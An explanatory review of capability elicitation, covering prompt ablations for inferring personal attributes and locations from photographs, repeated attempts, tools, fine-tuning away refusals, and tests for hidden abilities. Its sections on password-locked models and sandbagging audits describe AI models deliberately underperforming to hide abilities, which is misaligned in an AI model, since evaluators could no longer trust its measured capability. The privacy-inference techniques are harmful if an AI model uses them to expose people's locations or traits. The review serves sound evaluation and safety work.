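The accuracies correspond to 114, 421 and 430 right answers. With the plain question, GPT-4V refused 302 times. If it had answered all 302 correctly, it would have had 416 right answers (75.1%), five fewer than with the second prompt. So with the second prompt, GPT-4V correctly answered at least five questions that it had neither refused nor answered correctly with the plain one.

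This calculation assumes that refusals count as wrong answers, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. But the paper does suggest that safety training caused the plain prompt's low scores on some attributes, which makes sense only if refusals lower the score. The conclusion would hold even if the 20.6% covered only the questions that GPT-4V did not refuse. That score would then represent about 52 right answers, and adding 302 would bring the total to only 63.9%.

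The same counts put bounds on how much of the gain came from questions that GPT-4V had previously refused. It refused all but 252 questions under the plain prompt. Even if it got all 252 right under the second prompt, the other 169 of its 421 right answers must be to questions it had refused before. Previously refused questions account for between 55% and 98% of the 307-answer gain. If GPT-4V was equally accurate on both groups of questions under the second prompt, their share is about 75%.

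Better inference may not explain all of the remaining gain. The refusal rate counts only replies that cite safety concerns, so it would miss any in which GPT-4V said that a photograph did not reveal the answer. Guessing at random among two sexes, two kinds of marital status, five income brackets and six levels of education would score about 18% overall, even with every other answer wrong. The plain prompt scored 20.6%, which is low enough for a model this capable to suggest that many answers were missing or unusable.

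Some of the unusable answers may have been in the wrong form. With the plain question, GPT-4V did worst on sex, age, education, marital status and income. Tömekçe and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model more cautious about these attributes. That is plausible, but the scoring rules also require a fixed category or a range for these five, while they accept free text for the other three. The paper gives refusal rates only for all attributes together, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

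The scoring process also differed between prompts. The plain question set no answer format, so GPT-4 rewrote the replies in a standard form before scoring. Replies to the other two prompts needed no rewriting. The three guesses are probably less of a problem, since the scoring rules refer to a single prediction. GPT-4V also missed seven of the 128 labels for sex, which it could have avoided by listing both sexes if any of the three guesses could count as correct.

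Comparing results on only the 252 questions that GPT-4V did not refuse would have removed most of the effect of refusals. To find out what the written inference added, the researchers would have needed to test the second prompt without its request for reasoning, keeping the wording and format otherwise the same.

### The last nine answers

The final prompt scored 1.6 points higher than the second, a difference of nine correct answers. This is weak evidence for the further gain in accuracy that Tömekçe and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 74.1% to 81.1%, which includes the second prompt's 76.0%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the labels as independent although several can come from the same photograph. When the researchers ran the final prompt three times with slightly more random sampling, it scored 76.2%, 77.1% and 77.8%,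 a spread that is also 1.6 points.

A paired test of the two prompts would be more sensitive, but a net gain of nine would be significant at the 5% level only if at most 17 of the 554 results changed. The prompts are different enough that more than 17 probably did. The final prompt also did no better than the second on two of the eight attributes.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is hard to determine. The remaining refusals, about seven, disappeared in the same step and could account for most of the nine answers. The final prompt also added a step-by-step instruction, hints about which details to examine and a longer system prompt, all at once.

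This step also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the second prompt already asked for a detailed inference before the guess. The plain question is a poor direct-answer baseline too, since GPT-4V could still reason in its reply. The study therefore doesn't show how much chain-of-thought prompting helps with privacy inference, although the 57-point difference may look like a measure of it.

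Tömekçe and colleagues separately let GPT-4V choose up to three parts of a photograph to enlarge, which a program cropped and sent back to the model. Precise answers rose by 6.5 points for homes and by 4.3 points for the place of the photograph, which is again nine answers, out of 169. Answers that got at least the country right rose by 2.2 points for the place of the photograph and not at all for homes. This pattern makes sense if zooming mainly helps the model read small text, because a kitchen may already look American when the letter on the fridge is too small to read. But the model also got a second request, so part of the small gain may come from having another chance to answer.

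### Two prompts on five open models

The final prompt worked well for GPT-4V but not for some other models. Tömekçe and colleagues ran five open models with that prompt and with a simpler one, which they wrote because weaker models struggled to follow the longer instructions.

| Model | Complex prompt | Simple prompt | Rank with complex prompt | Rank with simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogAgent-VQA | 55.2% | 66.4% | 4 | 1 |
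| Idefics 80B | 59.0% | 65.7% | 3 | 2 |
| LLaVa-NeXT 34B | 59.4% | 57.0% | 1 | 3 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | 59.2% | 50.4% | 2 | 5 |
| LLaVa 1.5 13B | 52.7% | 53.2% | 5 | 4 |

Six of the ten pairs of models switch order when the prompt changes. Some of these reversals mean little, since the top three models with the complex prompt are within two correct answers of one another. The reversal between InternVL and CogAgent is clearer, as InternVL leads by 4 points with the complex prompt and trails by 16 with the simple one.

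The complex prompt lowered the average score of the five models by 1.4 points. Badly formatted replies probably explain little of the losses, because GPT-4 rewrote every open model's reply in the standard form before scoring. The long instructions more likely distracted some models from the photograph or left them without a definite guess. The two models that gained, LLaVa-NeXT and InternVL, are better at following instructions, according to the paper.

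For the main comparison, the researchers used the better of the two prompts for each open model to avoid understating what it could do. This suits their threat model, because someone who wants personal facts would also keep the prompt that works. Choosing the prompt using the same questions that determine the final score favours the open models slightly, but an 11-point difference for CogAgent is much too large to result from that choice.

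Gemini-Pro was tested only with the complex prompt and scored 60.8%. When the models are compared on that prompt, Gemini-Pro beats all five open models, though it leads LLaVa-NeXT by only eight answers. When each open model is scored on its better prompt, CogAgent and Idefics beat Gemini-Pro by about 5 points. This second comparison favors the open models because it uses the better of two scores for each of them, while Gemini-Pro's score with the simple prompt is unknown.

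Gemini-Pro's safety refusals make little difference to this ranking. It refused 4.6% of the questions, and if it had answered them all correctly, it would have scored 65.4%, just below Idefics. Its other non-answers affect the ranking more. When no person was visible, Gemini-Pro often replied that it could not infer the person's sex, and it scored close to chance on that attribute. It scored well below chance on marital status, perhaps for the same reason. Without these two attributes, Gemini-Pro leads CogAgent by about 66% to 62%. CogAgent's lead therefore depends on sex and marital status, where guessing carries no penalty.

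Tömekçe and colleagues draw two conclusions from the ranking. The first is that open models can already make accurate inferences, so better safeguards on commercial models would not remove the risk. This holds with either prompt, because even the lowest score in the table is 50.4%. The second is that privacy inference improves with general ability, since the ranking closely matches one from a general test of image understanding. This may well be true, but the match is weak support for it, because the ranking changes so much with the prompt that the match depends on which prompt each model received.

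### Accuracy in 2026

The version of GPT-4V in this study dates from November 2023. More recent studies of photographs mostly test one attribute, location. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of questioning GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, about 525 outdoor photographs from around the world. The set left out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place.

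| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 7.62% | 39.24% | 86.29% |
| Direct question with web search | 11.05% | 37.52% | 83.43% |
| Earlier structured method | 9.33% | 48.00% | 87.62% |
| New structured method with web search | 16.95% | 48.38% | 87.05% |

The new method has the model list visual clues, then narrow the location from country to street. The earlier method comes from Luo and colleagues, who used their DoxBench photographs to show how refusals can hide a model's skill.

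Refusals probably explain very little of the difference here. A refusal counts as wrong at every distance, so a method that mainly turned refusals into answers would also place many more photographs within 2,500 km. The new method placed 49 more photographs within 1 km than the direct question did, but only four more within 2,500 km, so the main change was that answers became more precise. This is better evidence than the GPT-4V experiment that the way of asking can improve the inference itself, even in a model that already reasons before it answers.

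The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone. Adding web search to the direct question raised accuracy within 1 km by 3.4 points, and the structured method raised it by another 5.9. But Shi and colleagues did not report results for the structured method without web search, and it might be much less useful that way. The method also uses two stages, so the model probably does more work per photograph.

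Gemini-3-Flash with the new method had the best result in the study. It placed 25.71% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location and half of them within about 9 km, at roughly 17 cents per photograph. Neither model was the strongest available in late 2026, so stronger models could probably do better.

The relevant accuracy figure depends on who is using the model. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* considers harms from both experts and the general public using AI geolocation. Someone who simply asks GPT-5-mini where a photograph was taken would get within 1 km about once in 13 attempts, compared with about once in six for someone who uses the structured method and web search.

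Other recent tests use a single way of asking. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong et al., 2026) tested eight models, mostly from 2025, on 172 of the DoxBench photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 44.6% of them, GPT-5 for 32.2% and GPT-4o for 14.9%. For the right street or block, the figures were 12.1%, 13.5% and 2.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 named the right country for only 48.9%, although every photograph came from California, so it probably declined to answer many of the questions. If so, its city and street scores are a poor measure of its skill. On 600 street-view images from 60 cities, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 67.3% but the right street for only 4.8%.

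For text, researchers still use the 2023 template. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 525 synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues had published in place of their private data. GPT-4o got 71.2% of the attributes right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.4%. In the original study, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these comments, with the small advantage of seeing the question each comment answered. Models may have stopped improving at this task, but it's also possible that the comments contain too little information for a much higher score, or that the old template suits newer models badly. Testing several prompts could help distinguish these explanations. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 100 different prompts, but used them to check whether a defence still worked when the wording changed.

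*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by varying the prompt of the model that might reveal personal facts, rather than the one that infers them. The study gave AI assistants private facts about a user, such as a health condition, and had them write routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. A second model read each message and tried to guess the private fact. When GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to overshare, it never stated the fact outright, but the second model's first guess still revealed it in 21.0% of cases, compared with 35.8% without the instruction. A case counts if any of five messages gives the fact away, and both figures subtract the rate for messages written without the private facts. Raising the assistant's reasoning effort from medium to high did not lower the 21.0% rate. The guessing model always used the same prompt, so a better prompt might have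 revealed more.

None of these studies gives a current figure for inferring someone's age, income or occupation from a photograph. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) provides data for such a test, with ten photographs of each of 251 people and labels for 12 attributes per person, including health and personality. Anyone repeating the GPT-4V ablation on this data would need to report refusals separately for each attribute, because the original results are hardest to interpret where the model refused to answer.

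## Comparing prompts with stronger ways of drawing out a capability

Rewording a prompt is the easiest way to get more out of a model, but a determined user can also run the model many times, give it tools or train it further. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The table lists the main methods in rough order of effort.

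| Method | What changes for the model | What it costs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The input text | Some writing and a few test runs | Anyone who can use the model |
| Repeated attempts | More chances to succeed | The price of each extra attempt, plus the work of choosing an answer | Anyone who can use the model and compare or check its answers |
| Tools and agent software | The ability to run code, look things up and correct mistakes over many steps | Programming work and many more tokens | Programmers with access to the model |
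| Fine-tuning | The weights, which are the numbers set in training | From one worked solution to over $1 million of computing | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service |

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

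If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A model that looks nearly useless in a single run can therefore be useful to someone who keeps trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts pass@k.

The formula exaggerates the benefit if p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest also averages 5%, but 100 attempts would solve only half the tasks, not the 99% the formula predicts. Measuring pass@k directly or fitting a curve to real results is safer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on professional-level hacking challenges, and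 estimated that reaching a pass@k of 75% would take 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could tolerate that many failures, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

Pass@k is also a poor measure of capability on tasks where nobody can recognise the right answer. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time, but they don't help someone who can't tell which guess is right.

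Someone who can't check a model's answers can instead sample several and choose the most common, but this helps only if the most common answer is right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent answers is right 75% of the time, but if it answers correctly 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. In both cases, there is over a 99% chance that at least one of the 11 answers is right. When Wallace and colleagues took votes on a multiple-choice biology test, gpt-oss-120b did no better than with single answers.

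McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run per task with ten runs, each with a tenth as many tokens. They also measured how much models gained from submitting further answers within a run, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. The table gives averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
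|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Ten short runs helped most on the exam and the medical questions, which models answered without tools, possibly in part because the long runs often ended early. The software stopped a run when the model kept repeating the same answer, which happened in 98% of the exam runs without feedback. The ten short runs therefore probably used more tokens, even though the total limit was the same. Newer models gained less from the extra runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, though this result is based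 on only 12 problems.

All these scores count a task as solved if any of the answers was right, so they assume a perfect way of choosing among the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of this loss on some benchmarks. Programmers can often use automatic tests to choose among answers, but people asking medical questions usually have no such check.

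### Tools and agent software

A model with a command line can run a program, read the error message and try again. Agent software keeps this loop going, passes the results back to the model and summarises earlier steps when the input grows too long.

A tool helps only if the model uses it well and the task needs it. In Shi and colleagues' photograph test, adding web search to the direct question increased the number of photographs located to within 1 km but slightly reduced the number located to within 25 km. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser and gave it one for the hacking challenges. 74% of the time, the model still didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. But on the biology tests, the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement.

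For agents, the token limit can matter as much as the choice of tools. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI uses as a test, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If a task needs more steps than the limit allows, the model will fail with every prompt, and comparing prompts will not reveal that the limit is the cause.

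AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The results in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) are consistent with this. As spending rose, agents solved more of the hacking challenges in Cybench but did not improve meaningfully on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work.

An agent that runs out of tokens may not do better with a larger limit, even on tasks that agents can check. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, yet simulating much larger budgets barely raised its success rate. The model may have been using its tokens without getting closer to a solution. An evaluator can check for this by reading the end of several failed runs before running longer ones.

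### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further, because the developer has published its weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tests that only prompt such a model and score its replies give a lower bound on the worst case, and fine-tuning tests are necessary before release.

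Wallace and colleagues ran tests of this kind before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, suitable training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

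The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a browser and to answer specialist questions. In some of these, it had to find errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of that gain must come from the model no longer refusing, so it is a poor measure of what the specialist training added. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model remained below the expert level of 54%, even after training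 on examples made for this purpose.

On the hacking challenges, the gain was small enough to be chance. Training on a stronger model's successful runs and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps each added at most four points. There were no refusals to remove on these tests, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on this sort of work, which may be why further training did so little.

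OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach its High capability level in either area. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) had found no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss for which such tests had been reported before release. Evaluators therefore have little public evidence on how much fine-tuning would add to stronger open models.

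It is also hard to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or created one. The answer depends partly on the training data. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the same training method can use human answers, search results or the model's own filtered attempts, which carry different information. The distinction matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt ablation missed something the model could already do. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights doesn't need to settle it, because an attacker could use a newly taught skill as easily as a revealed one.

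### Testing elicitation on a known hidden ability

An evaluator who fails to find an ability usually can't tell whether the method failed or the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by testing for abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter one. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

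A locked model's score with the password measures what it can do, and its score without the password is what an unsuspecting evaluator would see. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how much of the difference between the two scores they recovered. They fine-tuned either on demonstrations, which are worked solutions to example problems, or with reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

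A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations also helped with problems they didn't cover. For example, training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

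Poor demonstrations limited the locked models' scores, and adding more did not remove the limit. With solutions from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their own scores with the password. Good demonstrations also fell short on one task, explaining what was wrong with some code. Training on explanations from the model's own unlocked version closed the gap, so the model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

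Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code. In one version, in each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and then trained on its best 64 answers. Reinforcement learning failed on competition mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, a round of 640 attempts has about a 6% chance of producing a correct answer.

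### Whether the results carry over

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why an ability hidden by something other than a password might be harder to recover. The model might show the ability only under conditions more complicated than the presence of a password. Its ordinary answers might also never show any trace of the ability, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. The strong behaviour in their experiments may have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers had specifically trained it. In one experiment, small models password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

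*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied abilities that were hidden more carefully. One team trained five models, two of which hid abilities on at least one test. Another team had 160 hours of working time to find those two. It relied mainly on prompting, including solved examples and 16 system prompts, and classified only one of the five models correctly.

Prompting failed because it raised scores for reasons unrelated to a hidden ability. One of the two locked models improved less than some models with no hidden ability, and even irrelevant text such as Bible verses sometimes raised a model's score. Evaluators who looked only at that locked model would have seen only modest differences between prompts and might have concluded that it could do little more.

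The second team then had another 80 hours, during which it could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution from the test restored the full ability of the locked model that prompting had missed. The team ran out of time to try this on the other locked model, but a later analysis showed that it would have worked there too. Training on other tasks did not unlock the model that hid its ability on only one test, and training against refusals did not restore any ability in either model.

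A large gain after fine-tuning is weak evidence that an ability was hidden. One model with no hidden ability improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. On a hacking test, fine-tuning raised a password-locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the lock. The team also kept the version from whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself, which makes the gains somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

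These results support fine-tuning as a way to reveal abilities in models up to about 70 billion parameters, if someone can supply a correct solution to the task. They give much weaker support for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model may do best with strategies unlike a human's, in which case imitating human solutions could limit its performance.

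Researchers are also building tougher test models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses one trained so that both its answers and its internal computations change when the password is missing. An evaluator who can write the start of the model's reply can recover part of the hidden ability without any training. By December 2025, AISI had seen models deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously.

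### METR's procedure

Few evaluators can try every method in full. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposes a shortcut in which the evaluator makes a basic effort, studies the remaining failures and corrects only those that further work would easily fix.

The basic effort includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best available agent software. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of a long task. The evaluator then runs the model on a set of development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by how easy they would be to fix.

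| Kind of failure | Example | During development | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the model or its software, or decide to correct such cases by hand | Correct it only if that was the decision during development |
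| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it | Usually leave it as a failure |

A failure is probably spurious if it keeps recurring in the same form and an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. For example, a model that always acts as if a human will finish the work needs only a small correction. Inconsistent errors, such as sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how long a task will take, are harder to fix.

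The evaluator repeats this work until the spurious failures are gone and every major cause of failure has been addressed. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, addressing the five most important causes is enough. The evaluator runs the held-out test tasks only after finishing this work, then explains every failure in writing and looks for warning signs. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the fixes don't transfer. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and suggests using a password-locked model as a further check.

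Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

The score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats spurious failures. Suppose a model completes 20 of 50 test tasks and ten of its failures are refusals. Counting all ten as successes gives 60%. If the evaluator instead removes the refusals and reruns those tasks, and the model completes five of them, the score is 50%. Counting refusals as successes takes less work and suits a cautious safety test, but rerunning the tasks gives a better estimate.

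METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these groups. It also warned that the work is labour-intensive and that wrong classifications can raise or lower the score. METR says the wider testing protocol that includes these guidelines is meant for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars.

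Newer guidance still emphasizes reading failures but also calls for more information about effort and resources. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss-120b, it asked for graphs of scores against the amount of computing used, separate figures for failures due to refusal and failures due to inability, and a clear statement of the attacker's resources. OpenAI at least partly met all three requests, but provided a graph for only one evaluation. AISI's checklist for its own researchers calls for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of methods that did not work. It also relates elicitation methods to the skill, knowledge and computing resources that different attackers would have.

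Token limits have changed the most. METR's 2024 protocol set each task's token budget to at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. AISI now tests at several budgets and is developing a rule for when a budget is large enough, based on whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks.

### When a prompt ablation is enough

A prompt ablation is enough when the only decision is which prompt to use. A company that will ask a model one question per document, without tools or repeated attempts, can compare prompts under those conditions and ignore what fine-tuning might add. An ablation can also show that a model has an ability if one prompt produces convincing successes on new questions.

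Prompting alone can be nearly enough for a misuse test if the attacker can only send prompts, the task is short and wrong answers are hard to recognise. The attacker in Tömekçe and colleagues' threat model, who wants personal facts from many photographs at little cost, roughly fits this description. Even in that study, though, the two best prompts scored almost the same before the model had reached its limit. GPT-4V gave precise answers about people's homes more often when it could enlarge parts of the photograph.

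The elicitation gap can be large even when a model scores about the same with every prompt, because all the prompts may face the same obstacle. A model may do equally badly with ten prompts because it refuses each time, needs a calculator or runs out of tokens. On tasks where success is easy to check, each prompt may work only 5% of the time, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts is far more likely to succeed at least once. The gap can also be large if an attacker has the weights, because testing different prompts doesn't show what training could change.

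An evaluator can look for such a gap without repeating the whole test. They can usually afford to rerun a random sample of perhaps 50 tasks that the model failed under every prompt, separately trying ten attempts per task, a token limit ten times as high, and a relevant tool. If fine-tuning is possible, training the model on a few correct solutions to other tasks of the same kind is another useful test. If the model solves many of the sampled tasks with any one of these methods, the ablation has missed something an attacker could use. If it doesn't, the gap is probably small for an attacker limited to those methods, but someone with $1 million for training might still get much more from the model.

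## From a prompt ablation to a release decision

Suppose a developer decides not to publish the weights of any model that scores 60% or more on Tömekçe and colleagues' photograph test, a limit invented for this example. CogAgent scored 55.2% with the complex prompt and 66.4% with the simple one, so it would pass only with the complex prompt. If the developer used only that prompt, all five open models in the study would pass.

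The error bars on either result would not show the developer that the prompt matters, because they account for chance in the choice of questions but not for the choice of prompt. If the 554 labels are independent, the 95% interval runs from 51.1% to 59.3% for the complex prompt and from 62.5% to 70.3% for the simple one, so each interval lies entirely on one side of the limit.

A developer that wants to release the model also has a motive to prefer the complex prompt. It can guard against this by fixing the limit, and the rule for choosing a prompt, before anyone sees a score. METR describes a similar temptation in its protocol for testing autonomous agents. It thinks a developer whose model crosses a limit should often pause and build better tests, but warns that pressure to release could lead the developer to build tests that give the answer it wants.

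### Getting from a score to a decision

According to METR, a developer needs to know three things before it can base a decision on a score: what probability of catastrophe it will accept, how likely a model with that score is to cause one, and how much better the model could do with more training or elicitation. METR's example of an acceptable probability is less than 1% over a developer's lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. METR offered no general rule for converting scores into precautions because it did not have one it could defend.

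For a misuse test, the evaluator starts with the held-out score of the strongest prompt that fits the threat model. The evaluator then adds an allowance, because a misuser might put in more effort than the evaluator did, and compares the total with the limit.

In a hypothetical example, the best of 12 prompts scores 48% on 2,000 held-out questions. To estimate the allowance, the evaluator takes a random 200 of the questions that the model got wrong and asks them again with an image-enlarging tool and a majority vote over ten attempts. The model gets 24 right, or 12%. If its other errors are similar, the new method would correct 12% of the 52% that the model got wrong, raising the score by about 6 points to 54%. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the new method could also miss some questions that the model previously got right.

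Sampling error in the two measurements is about 3 points either way, so the total is probably still below the 60% limit. If the evaluator had retried only 50 questions and the model had got six right, the measured rate would also be 12%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%, which could put the total above 60%. For results this close to a limit, METR recommends repeating the runs until the 95% interval falls below the limit, with a correction for stopping early, or else treating the model as above the limit.

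Small gains in success rates can matter a great deal if the limit refers to something other than accuracy. METR sorts its agent tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level taking people about four times as long as those at the level below. Adding up the success rates for all the levels gives a number L, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels, and zero on the other two, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised its success rate by 10 percentage points on each of the five hardest levels, L would rise to 3.84 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

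The score and the limit also have to be based on the same conditions. Suppose the developer set the limit at 60% because an older model scored that with a plain question and caused no known harm. Comparing a new model's best-prompt score with that limit would be too strict. The developer should either compare plain-question scores or retest the older model with the stronger prompt.

### Why published weights need a larger allowance

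The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, so the allowance only has to cover improvements that users might find before the next round of testing. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can keep improving their prompts for as long as the model is worth using. They can also fine-tune the model, and METR says a decision to release the weights has to take this into account.

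The table continues the invented example. It assumes that users' methods improve the score by 4 points a year, that the developer retests the hosted model after six months, and that people use the published weights for three years.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, held-out questions | 48% | 48% |
| Tool and repeated attempts | +6 | +6 |
| Later improvements by users | +2 | +12 |
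| Fine-tuning | 0 | +5 |
| Adjusted score | 56% | 71% |
| Compared with a limit of 60% | Below | Above |

The same test result therefore supports hosting the model but not publishing it. Adding the gains is a simplification, since a fine-tuned model might benefit either less or more from a better prompt. The figure for later improvements is the hardest to estimate. Special prompting and a tool for running code raised GPT-4's score on competition mathematics by about 30 points, so 12 points over three years could be far too low for some tasks.

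A hosted model can move into the right-hand column if someone steals its weights, so METR suggests separate limits for possessing the weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building an improved version.

### Anthropic's 2024 admission

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which logs the changes since the first version, shows how hard it is to turn a safety margin into a rule. The table compares three versions. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods.

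| Version | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1% of compute | A sixfold buffer in scale | Tests every three months |
| October 2024 | Match what likely adversaries would do | Informal estimates of how scaling and research would change the results | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements |
| July 2026 | No rule in the main text | No fixed figure | A risk report every three to six months |

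When Anthropic replaced the first version, it also reviewed how well it had followed that version. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic said that an internal report disclosed these limitations, that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and that it was now tracking such gaps systematically. It also said that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions.

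Anthropic and one of its employees have described the size of the problem differently. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that the missing techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance". In a reply to the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that "there was significant under-elicitation". According to the reply, the risk was low because the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them past.

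The staff member's argument is better. An elicitation gap is tolerable if it is much smaller than the model's distance from the limit, so even a small gap is too large when the model is close to the limit. But none of these statements gives the size of the gap or the distance, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. They also don't identify the evaluations. Judging by Sprague and colleagues' results, leaving out chain-of-thought prompting would probably lower scores only a little on a test of biological facts but a great deal on one that requires calculation.

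Haste was part of the problem. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The teams had finished the latest round three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

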